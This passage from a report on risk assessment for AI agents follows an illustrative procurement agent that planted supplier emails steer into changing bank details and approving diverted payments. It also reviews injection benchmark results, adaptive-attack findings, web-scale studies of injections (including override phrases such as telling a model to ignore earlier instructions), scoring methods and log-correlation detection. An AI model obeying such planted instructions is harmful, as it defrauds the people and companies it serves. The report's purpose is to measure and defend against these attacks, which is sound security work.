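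Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attacks. The table gives the results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. In the first two settings, the safeguard is a probe that inspects tool outputs. In the browser, it is "auto mode", which adds a second check on the agent's actions.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
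|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

The browser row shows no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are in effect only 129 trials, and the limit rises to about 2.3 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

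The setting in which an agent works affects an attack's chance of success as much as safeguards do. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.82 per cent of attempts when the model used a computer's graphical interface and in 29.7 per cent when it used a browser. Different attackers produced the two figures, so the browser may not account for the whole difference. Still, an assessor who had only the first figure would greatly underestimate how often attacks on a browser agent succeed.

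Gray Swan now publishes its own results for models from many developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises a model. It was 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, slightly higher for Anthropic's models, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download.

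### Tasks that cross several applications

The office tasks in AgentDojo already involve email, a calendar and cloud storage. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has longer workflows in shopping, GitHub and daily life, according to *StepGuard* (2026). AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by ignoring everything an outsider asks. The manufacturer has the same problem, since suppliers send legitimate requests to the address an attacker would use.

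PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attackers' goals include stealing data and manipulating systems. Attacks succeeded in 10.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5. The margins of error for the first two are about four percentage points, so the test doesn't establish which is safer. PromptArmor labels these figures "k=5", presumably for five attempts per case. The rate for Opus 5 is still five times what Anthropic reported for 15 attempts on the shared benchmark. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises the high success rates as a strength of its benchmark, but the tasks are closer to a procurement agent's work than a short exercise would be.

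These tests generally run an agent on one task, so they would miss an attack path like the procurement one, where the payment can happen in a later session.

### How often attackers try

Researchers have to look outside the laboratory to measure how often attacks are attempted. In a study from April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. It then used a language model to classify whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The last two stages were necessary because most initial matches came from articles about prompt injection.

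Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page, but Google found little sophistication. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so the 32 per cent rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, and the phrase search could miss unusual wording. Above all, a malicious web page reaches only the agents that happen to read it. The study covers no private mailboxes, so the manufacturer cannot use it to estimate how many hostile messages to expect from supposed suppliers.

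In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the injections use one of a few templates, and about 70 per cent are in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Some were placed by website owners who want to keep AI systems from using their content, so not all of them are attacks. The researchers also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8 per cent of cases, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

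The manufacturer's own records are a better guide to the frequency of attempts. Its finance staff may know how often fraudsters have sent false notices of new bank details, and a search of the supplier mailbox could show whether any messages contained text meant for an AI agent. Both sources would miss attempts that nobody recognised.

The published studies cover the three quantities as follows:

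| Study | How often attackers try | Whether an attempt steers the agent | Whether the agent completes the path | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2025) | No | Yes, combined with completion | The injection task only | Attempts, and repeated attempts |
| Gray Swan contest (2025) | No | Yes | In scenarios that require an action | Sessions |
| Indirect injection contest (2026) | No | Yes, combined with completion | Within the scenario | Attempts |
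| Nasr and colleagues | No | Yes, under adaptive attack | In the AgentDojo tests | Cases, after many revisions |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | No | Yes, combined with completion | Within the scenario | Attempts and scenarios |
| PromptArmor | No | Yes, combined with completion | Within a long task | Test cases |
| Google | Trend on public web pages | No | No | Change in malicious detections |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Number on public web pages | Yes | No | Pages, and separate experiments |

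### What repetition does to the odds

An attacker who fails can usually write again. If a path succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the procurement path, p is 0.12, so each attempt has a 0.88 chance of failing. If the attacker tries 20 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.88²⁰, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.92.

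If all 20 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success stays at 0.12. This would happen if a single unknown fact decided every attempt, such as whether the agent's filter catches the only trick the attacker knows.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agent has a weakness the attacker can exploit. Each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success if the weakness exists and no chance if it doesn't. The first attempt still has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of success.

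| Attempts | Independent | Weakness that may or may not exist | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | Nearly 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Test results can be compared with the formula. When CAISI repeated its five injection tasks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. The next table shows figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's account of its system card. They are for an agent using a graphical interface without safeguards.

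| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Shared benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| System card, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

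Repeated attempts raised the attacker's chance of success in every test, but by less than they would have if attempts were independent. This is probably because the average success rate combines easy scenarios with hard ones. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Its 0.54 per cent success rate amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts worked. If attempts in that scenario are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average describes neither that scenario nor the other 13, and a company doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario its own agent will resemble.

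Each failed attempt also gives someone a chance to notice the attack, which Anthropic mentions as a reason real attackers get fewer tries than its testers. Suppose each attempt on the procurement agent has a 0.12 chance of succeeding and a 0.10 chance of failing and being spotted by a clerk, after which the company blocks the attacker. The chance of success within 20 attempts then falls from 0.92 to about 0.54. A detection system can therefore lower the likelihood of a path without making any single attempt harder. The exploitability scores in the previous section do not include this effect.

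The frequency of attempts is even more uncertain. If the manufacturer expects one attempt every ten years, a 0.12 chance of success per attempt gives a yearly likelihood of a successful attack of about 1 per cent. With 20 independent attempts a year, that likelihood rises to 92 per cent.

### From a benchmark to a local estimate

A company can't copy a benchmark rate into its risk assessment, because the rate depends on the test conditions. The rate may be higher than the company would see if the test uses only the most effective attacks or gives the attacker feedback that an outsider wouldn't have. It may be lower if the attacks are old, because current models may resist them but still fail against new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, and Anthropic has stopped reporting Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark because its models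 scored at or near the maximum. These errors may not cancel out, and no general correction factor exists.

Comparing figures from different developers is also risky. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta report prompt injection differently. A rate measured with safeguards on a public benchmark is not directly comparable to one measured without safeguards in a browser.

Local testing replaces the benchmark's conditions with the company's own. The manufacturer could set up a copy of its procurement agent with the same model, instructions, tools and approval rules, but with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money. Testers would send it hostile messages mixed with ordinary mail, then let later sessions process the invoices. In an illustrative test, the results might be:

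| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the hostile message | 200 | – |
| Agent follows the instructions | 60 | 0.3 |
| False bank details enter the record | 30 | 0.5 |
| Agent approves the payment | 24 | 0.8 |

The last column contains the conditional estimates that the product rule needs. The table also shows where a control would have attacks to stop. A benchmark that reported only 24 successes in 200 runs would leave out the 30 runs in which the agent obeyed but something blocked the edit. If the edits were blocked only because a clerk happened to be attentive, the company shouldn't rely on that protection.

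With 200 independent runs, the overall rate of 12 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the testers reworded ten basic ideas 20 times each, the runs are not independent and the real margin is wider. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of rewording mattered. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The worst of these attacks succeeded in 19 tasks after training on the larger collection and in 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools had reused a few tricks in many wordings. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The manufacturer should therefore count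 how many techniques its testers tried, as well as how many messages they sent.

The testers should also be free to revise a message after it fails. After the same researchers trained agents to check each action against the user's request, ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their messages about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. A company that tested only with ready-made attacks would have had little warning of this.

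A local success rate applies only to the agent as tested, and replacing the model can raise or lower it. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8, 3.7 per cent on Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent on Sonnet 5. If a company switched its browser agent from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 to get better work, attacks would succeed about four times as often unless its safeguards stopped the additional ones.

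## How are impact and likelihood judged and recorded?

In the illustrative test, about one in eight hostile messages led to the theft of a payment from the invented manufacturer. To decide how much to spend on preventing these thefts, the manufacturer has to estimate the harm from each one and the number in a year. It also has to record how it reached both estimates, because the people who review the agent next year may not have tested it.

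### What determines the impact

The operation at the end of the path determines the kind of harm. NIST lists harm to an organisation's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation, and allows assessors to record a separate value for each. Separate values matter when the victims differ. A leaked payroll file may cost the manufacturer little directly but expose every employee to identity theft, which a single financial rating would not show. A diverted payment harms both the manufacturer and the supplier, which has delivered its goods but has not been paid.

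Impact also grows with the amount of money or the number of people affected. The procurement agent can edit any supplier record, so one message could redirect payments meant for one supplier or for all of them, unless something outside the model limits the number of edits.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility as one of the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its autonomy. A summary by the software company LatticeFlow AI, *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, gives deletion, external communications and payments as examples of irreversible actions. In practice, some actions are easier to reverse than others. Staff can restore an old supplier record in minutes and a bank may recover a recent payment, but nobody can take back private data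 that strangers have copied. The impact rating should therefore cover what the company expects to lose after any recovery.

A theft can cause a much larger loss if it takes longer to discover. Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer an invoice for $50,000 every week and complains about missing payments after four weeks. By then the attacker has received $200,000, which is the loss per theft used in the calculations below. If the manufacturer noticed after one week, it would lose $50,000. A limit on single payments may not help. IMDA describes agents that need human approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. If that amount were $100,000, all four payments would go through without approval.

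Finally, the harm may spread to systems that trust the result. LatticeFlow AI gives the example of a false inventory figure that leads later steps to order too much or too little. NIST's 2012 catalogue of threats includes a similar event, in which an attacker puts "false but believable data" into an organisation's systems and people then make poor decisions or lose confidence in the data. If a second factory copies the manufacturer's supplier records, it may pay the attacker too. Even if it doesn't, staff may have to recheck every account number after the first theft.

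### Rating likelihood on NIST's scales

NIST has assessors rate likelihood in three steps. They first rate how likely an attacker is to start the attack, considering the attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets. They then rate how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started, given the system's weaknesses and circumstances, and combine the two ratings in a table. Both ratings use the same five levels:

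| Level | Score out of 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Almost certain |
| High | 80–95 | Highly likely |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Somewhat likely |
| Low | 5–20 | Unlikely |
| Very low | 0–4 | Highly unlikely |

Tests of the agent can inform only the rating of how likely an attack is to succeed, not the rating of how likely someone is to attempt it. Keeping the two ratings separate also shows which controls affect each one. For example, a telephone check makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop anyone from trying.

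The overall likelihood depends on whether the assessor rates one attempt or a whole year. Suppose the manufacturer expects 20 attempts a year, so the likelihood of an attempt is very high. Each attempt has a 0.12 chance of success, which is low if the scores are read as percentages, and NIST's table combines very high and low into moderate. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is 0.92. The likelihood of success is then high, and the overall likelihood is very high. The yearly rating is better for this path because NIST requires a stated period and lets assessors consider frequency when an attack is almost certain.

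The manufacturer has to decide for itself whether to read the scores as percentages. NIST explains that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not probabilities in the strict sense, and the table doesn't multiply them. For example, an attack that is certain to be attempted and has a 12 per cent chance of working has a 12 per cent chance overall. That would be low on the scale, but the table rates it moderate. This is cautious, but it means the combined rating isn't a reliable guide to the percentage.

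### Factors specific to agents

NIST's scales predate AI agents, so they give little help in deciding what makes one agent riskier than another. Singapore has published two sets of guidance on this. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released its final addendum on 17 June 2026, and its measures are voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). CSA expects agents to have a greater potential impact because of their capabilities and their access to tools and data.

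According to another law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, organisations should assess the agent's autonomy, model the threats (with taint tracing if useful) and identify the risks that come with the agent's capabilities. They can then decide what to address first based on likelihood, impact, available resources and risk appetite, meaning how much risk they are willing to take. Two companies with the same likelihood and impact ratings may therefore reasonably choose different priorities.

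IMDA's framework lists more specific factors. The first version appeared in January 2026. *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (Kok, 2026) mentions access to sensitive data and level of autonomy as factors that can affect both likelihood and impact. In May, version 1.5 added the use of third-party agents and the complexity of the system as factors in likelihood, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). LatticeFlow AI's list also includes how much error the field can tolerate, access to external systems, the scope and reversibility of actions, and the complexity of the task.

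IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). On an attack path, the action-space mainly limits the impact, while autonomy mainly affects likelihood, because a more autonomous agent takes more steps that no person sees. The procurement agent can move money without approval, so it would rate badly on both impact and likelihood. A reviewer can use the factors as a checklist, but still has to judge how much each one should change a rating.

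### Expected loss and the worst years

The Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) method replaces the levels with quantities. Jack Jones, a security manager, devised it, and The Open Group, a standards body, publishes it. FAIR measures risk by how often losses occur and how large they are. Loss event frequency is the number of attempts in a period multiplied by the chance that an attempt causes a loss. FAIR calls this chance "vulnerability", a word that elsewhere usually means a flaw. Loss magnitude covers the direct loss and the losses that follow when others react, such as when a regulator imposes a fine or a customer leaves.

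For the procurement path, the illustrative figures are:

Loss event frequency = 20 attempts × 0.12 = 2.4 thefts a year

Expected loss = 2.4 × $200,000 = $480,000 a year

This calculation assumes that each attempt targets a different supplier, since diverting the same supplier's money twice would gain the attacker nothing.

The expected loss is an average over many possible years, and it stays the same no matter how the attempts depend on each other, but the losses in the worst years differ greatly. If the attempts are independent, the manufacturer will probably lose something every year but rarely a large amount. If they all succeed or fail together, it will lose nothing in most years and $4 million in a bad one. The table also includes the middle case from the test evidence, where the agent has a 0.2 chance of having an exploitable weakness and, if it does, each attempt has a 0.6 chance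 of success.

| How the attempts relate | Expected yearly loss | Chance of no loss | Chance of losing over $1 million | Largest loss with at least a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $480,000 | 8% | 3% | $1.2 million |
| Weakness that may or may not exist | $480,000 | 80% | 20% | $3.2 million |
| One shared fate | $480,000 | 88% | 12% | $4 million |

A company that could survive losing $1.2 million but not $4 million would need to know which row applies to it. The lower two rows are also harder to learn from, because several consecutive years without an incident would be normal even if the agent had a serious weakness.

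All three rows assume that the manufacturer leaves the path open after the first theft. If it closed the path immediately, it would lose at most $200,000 a year. The expected loss would fall to about $184,000 if the attempts are independent, and to $24,000 if they all succeed or fail together. But the first theft goes unnoticed for four weeks, and at 20 attempts a year, one or two more attempts would occur in that time. Faster discovery therefore reduces both the size of each theft and the number of thefts.

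FAIR's weakness here is that it needs figures the manufacturer may not have. With one attempt every ten years instead of 20 a year, the expected loss would be $2,400, or a two-hundredth of the first estimate. FAIR handles this uncertainty by using ranges instead of single numbers and simulating many possible years. The simulation shows how uncertain the estimate is but doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

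### What remains after a telephone check

Suppose a clerk telephones the supplier before the first payment to any changed account. In the illustrative figures, this lowers the chance that the last step succeeds from 0.8 to 0.1:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015 |
| Expected thefts a year | 2.4 | 0.3 |
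| Expected loss a year | $480,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance of at least one theft a year, if attempts are independent | 92% | 26% |

The residual risk is the $60,000 that the manufacturer still expects to lose each year. At 20 attempts a year, the check saves an average of $420,000 a year, so it is clearly worth having if it costs $20,000 a year in staff time. It pays for itself as long as attackers try about once a year, but at one attempt every ten years it would save only about $2,100 a year. The manufacturer therefore only needs to know whether attackers are likely to try more than about once a year, not precisely how often.

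The 0.1 miss rate also needs evidence. Suppose the testers got 30 false accounts into the records and the clerk missed three. The true miss rate could then be between about 2 and 27 per cent, so the residual loss could be between about $13,000 and $160,000, even if the other figures are exact. NIST suggests reporting such ranges to communicate uncertainty.

The source of the telephone number may matter more than the size of the test. The agent can edit supplier records, so planted instructions could make it replace the telephone number along with the bank details. A clerk who took the number from the record would then call the attacker, and the check would fail. The number has to come from a source the agent can't edit, such as the signed paper contract.

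Attackers may also respond to a control by choosing another time, target or method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A dishonest supplier, for example, could turn to the disputed-invoice path on the manufacturer's map, and that path needs its own estimate.

A different control would reduce the size of each theft. If the manufacturer held back every payment after the first to a changed account until the supplier confirmed receipt, a successful attack would cost $50,000 instead of $200,000. With this control alone, the expected loss would be $120,000, twice as much as with the telephone check alone, but the loss in the worst possible year would fall from $4 million to $1 million. The telephone check makes that worst year much less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens. With both controls, the expected loss would be $15,000.

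### Does AIVSS score a path or a single weakness?

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to show how much an agent's abilities worsen a technical flaw. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. It starts from a CVSS score and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

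AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table summarizes OWASP's condition for a full score on each factor and gives an illustrative score for the procurement agent.

| Factor | An agent scores 1 if it… | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in live or critical systems without human sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
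| Language | plans and uses tools directly from prompts in ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | makes decisions from broad signals about its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | varies widely in what it does, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | keeps memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | can switch between roles or customers' accounts | 0 |
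| Multi-agent | works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. If the procurement agent's weakness to planted instructions has an illustrative CVSS score of 7.0, then:

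Uplift = 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455

AIVSS = (7.0 + 1.455) × 1.00 = 8.5 (rounded)

That score is in the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Changing the path and checking how the score changes would show whether the score describes the path.

The telephone check, counted as a strong control, lowers the score by one third, to 5.7, but lowers the expected loss by seven eighths. A control that stopped every theft would also give 5.7, because 0.67 is the lowest mitigation factor available. OWASP justifies this limit by arguing that no control can remove all the risk from a system whose behaviour is hard to predict, and calls the value provisional until organisations report how well their controls work. The formula also leaves out the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, as well as the number of attempts, so an attack that criminals try once in ten years gets the same threat multiplier, 1.00, as one they try every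 day.

Suppose the agent is split in two, so that one agent reads email and edits records while the other approves payments. The attack path and the $200,000 at stake stay the same, but there are now two weaknesses, because the first agent obeys strangers' emails and the second trusts the supplier record. AIVSS scores each weakness separately and has no rule for combining the scores, and OWASP warns against averaging them.

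AIVSS can at least record how far the damage might spread. It requires version 4.0 of CVSS, which separately rates the effects on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system a compromised agent can reach, including through other agents. An assessor who followed this advice would count the stolen payment when scoring the first agent. But the second agent's score might count the same payment again, and neither score would reflect how often the intermediate steps succeed.

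AIVSS therefore scores one weakness at a time, with some account of its surroundings. OWASP calls the uplift "Vulnerability-Specific" and has assessors calculate it for each vulnerability.

The scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In nine of the ten worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.3 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.3 and 10.0. An agent that shuts off a city's water supply gets 9.2, and one that keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session gets 9.7. Both scores are in the critical band, and OWASP advises readers to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. But a manager with a limited budget would want to know that the water supply failure affects a whole city when deciding which problem to fix first.

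The uplift, which is the amount the agent's abilities add to the score, may be more useful than the final score. In OWASP's example, a minor flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. Most of the AIVSS score is uplift, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. That advice suits attacks that use planted instructions, because no patch reliably stops them.

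### The register entry

A risk register records the assessment so that others can check and update it. NIST's template for attacks has 13 columns, covering the threat, the attacker, the weaknesses, the likelihood ratings, the impact and the resulting risk. To describe a path across systems, the manufacturer should add the entry point, the steps and the identities used at each step. It also needs to record who owns the risk and what would make the entry out of date.

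Assessors use one column of the template to rate how relevant a threat is, from "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it to "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. If the rating falls below the organisation's threshold, they leave the remaining columns blank. The procurement path would be rated "predicted", because the Five Eyes agencies described a similar scenario as a hypothetical. A company that only assessed threats it had already seen would drop the path before estimating its likelihood or impact.

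In the example entry below, the manufacturer counts a loss of $100,000 to $1 million as moderate and $1 million to $10 million as high.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | Supplier email to diverted payment |
| Date and period | 1 October 2026; likelihoods cover the next 12 months |
| Relevance | Predicted: government agencies have described a similar scenario |
| Entry point | Supplier mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone |
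| Steps | 1. The agent follows planted instructions (0.3). 2. It changes the supplier's bank details (0.5). 3. It approves the supplier's invoices (0.8). |
| Identities | An outside sender with no account; the agent's service account for all three steps |
| Consequential operation | Payment to an account that the supplier doesn't own |
| Likelihood of attempts | Very high: 20 a year, based on the false bank notices that finance staff received last year |
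| Likelihood of harm once attempted | High: 0.12 per attempt in 200 test runs, or 0.92 over the year if attempts are independent |
| Overall likelihood | Very high |
| Impact | Moderate: $200,000 per theft, from four weekly invoices of $50,000; high if many attempts succeed together |
| Risk before new controls | Moderate; expected loss $480,000, worst case $4 million |
| Confidence | Low for the number of attempts, since last year's notices targeted people; moderate for success rates and impact |
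| Existing controls | The agent compares each invoice with the contract and the supplier record; this does not detect false bank details |
| New control | A clerk telephones the supplier before the first payment to a changed account, using the number in the signed contract; the payment waits if nobody answers |
| Residual risk | Moderate; expected loss $60,000, range $13,000 to $160,000 from the test of the check alone |
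| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Acceptance | The finance director accepts the residual risk until 1 April 2027 |
| Review triggers | A new model, tool or permission; a change to the approval rules; another system starting to use the supplier record; any attempted or successful diversion; signs that clerks are skipping calls |

The reasons for a rating matter as much as the rating itself. NIST observes that experts can reach very different ratings when the levels aren't clearly defined, and that recording the reasons for each rating makes an assessment easier to repeat. For example, if the record shows that the figure of 20 attempts came from a count of notices sent to people, next year's reviewer can replace that figure without redoing the tests.

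The owner should be someone who can change the payment process. The engineers who run the agent can adjust its instructions, but they can't require a clerk to phone a supplier. The formal acceptance follows LatticeFlow AI's summary of the Singapore framework, which calls for organisations to evaluate and formally accept the residual risk. An expiry date prevents an old acceptance from covering an agent that has since changed.

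LatticeFlow AI lists model updates, changes to tools, new areas of use, declining performance and new regulations as triggers for a review. Minor changes to a prompt need a light review, while critical changes require an immediate new risk assessment. A path across systems should also be reviewed when a connected system changes, because the risk can change even if nobody has touched the agent. If the second factory starts copying supplier records, the impact rises, and the team responsible for that change may not know that the agent exists.

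The last trigger in the entry is there because people sometimes approve requests without examining them. According to Baker McKenzie, the Singapore framework recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. For the telephone check, the manufacturer could compare the number of changed accounts with the number of calls. If clerks start confirming every change within seconds, the 0.1 in the calculation no longer applies.

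### Should the manufacturer keep its risk matrix?

The register rates the risk as moderate both before and after the telephone check, although the check cuts the expected loss from $480,000 to $60,000. The ratings come from NIST's example of a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood and an impact into a level of risk. For the two levels of impact in the register entry, it gives these results:

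| Overall likelihood | Risk if impact is moderate | Risk if impact is high |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | Low | Low |
| Very low | Very low | Low |

The check lowers the overall likelihood from very high to high. With a moderate impact, the risk is moderate in both cases, so the colour of the cell does not show the reduction in likelihood.

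Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described this problem and several others in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Because each cell covers a wide range, very different risks can receive the same rating. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The inputs also depend on judgement, so two people may place the same risk in different cells. And the ratings don't show how much loss a control would prevent for its cost, which a manager needs to know to divide a budget.

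A matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. For example, with the manufacturer's money bands and the likelihood scores read as percentages, a 20 per cent chance of a $9 million loss has low likelihood and high impact, so the matrix rates it low. A 25 per cent chance of a $150,000 loss has moderate likelihood and moderate impact, so the matrix rates it moderate. The manufacturer would therefore deal with the second risk first, although the first has an expected loss of $1.8 million, 48 times the second's $37,500.

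Cox found that errors of this kind are worst when the more likely risks are the less harmful ones. He argued that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. Attack paths may often fit this pattern, because companies tend to put their strongest controls around their most consequential operations.

Cox also proposed a minimum standard that every risk in a matrix's highest category must be larger than every risk in its lowest. This is a sensible test of a company's own matrix, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like the one above between neighbouring categories.

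Defenders of matrices usually argue that the alternatives need better information than most companies have. NIST points out that calculations lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden judgements or very uncertain values, and that their benefits may not justify the time they take. It considers a rating based on a few factors appropriate when a system is still being planned and little is known about it. Qualitative ratings are also easier to explain to the people who have to decide. The manufacturer's figures support part of this defence, since its expected loss changes by a factor of 200 depending on how often attackers try.

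But a matrix doesn't remove that uncertainty. An assessor who rates the frequency of attempts as "very high" is making the same guess as one who writes down 20 a year, but the rating is harder to check. The rough calculation also showed that the telephone check is worth its cost if there is about one attempt a year or more, which the matrix could not show.

The manufacturer can reasonably keep using the matrix to first sort many paths and to report to managers. It should record the figures behind each rating, and for any path that ends in a consequential operation, it should compare controls by the expected loss and the loss in the worst year. It should also look more closely at any low-rated path with a very large possible loss before dropping that path from the list.

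## How can events from several systems be joined to detect a path?

The register entry for the procurement path assumes that a diverted payment goes unnoticed for four weeks, until the supplier complains. The manufacturer could find out much sooner, because the path leaves entries in four logs. Event correlation means joining log entries from different systems to show that they belong to one course of action. Companies usually do this with a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs in one place. *Peacock* (2026) explains that security teams use these systems to connect events that may look harmless separately but together point to an attack.

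### Four entries that look normal

Suppose the hostile email arrives on day 1 and the supplier's next invoice falls due on day 18. The logs might then contain these illustrative entries:

| Log | Entry | Why it looks legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mail log | Day 1, 09:02. Message M-81 from an outside address reaches the supplier mailbox. | Suppliers write every day. |
| Agent trace | Day 1, 09:04. In run R-17, the agent reads M-81 and updates supplier record S-204. | Reading mail and updating records is the agent's job. |
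| Repository audit log | Day 1, 09:04. The service account svc-procure changes the bank details in S-204. | The service account has permission, and suppliers sometimes change banks. |
| Payment log | Day 18, 14:30. In run R-560, svc-procure approves a $50,000 invoice from supplier S-204. | The invoice is genuine and matches the contract and the record. |

The agent trace, which records the agent's steps, comes closest to showing the attack because it contains both the message and the edit. But every genuine change of bank leaves the same two steps in the trace.

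### Building the sequence

Joining the entries takes four steps:

1. Collect the entries in a store that the agent cannot alter. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events each source sends with the events that arrive, because a difference may mean that someone has tampered with the logs.
2. Convert them to a common format that records who acted, what they did, to which object and when. All times should be in one time zone.
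3. Link them. M-81 appears in the mail log and the agent trace, and S-204 appears in the other three logs. Where two entries share no object, a trace identifier, the user, the agent's identity or the time may connect them.
4. Test the joined sequence against a rule or a graph.

A rule for this path could raise an alert when four conditions hold: a supplier's bank details changed, the agent had read text from outside the company in the run that changed them, no clerk confirmed the change, and the agent then approved an invoice from that supplier. No single log has enough information to test all four. The rule doesn't depend on recognising planted instructions, so rewording the email wouldn't help an attacker avoid detection. It would also flag a genuine change that a clerk forgot to confirm, which the company would probably want to know about.

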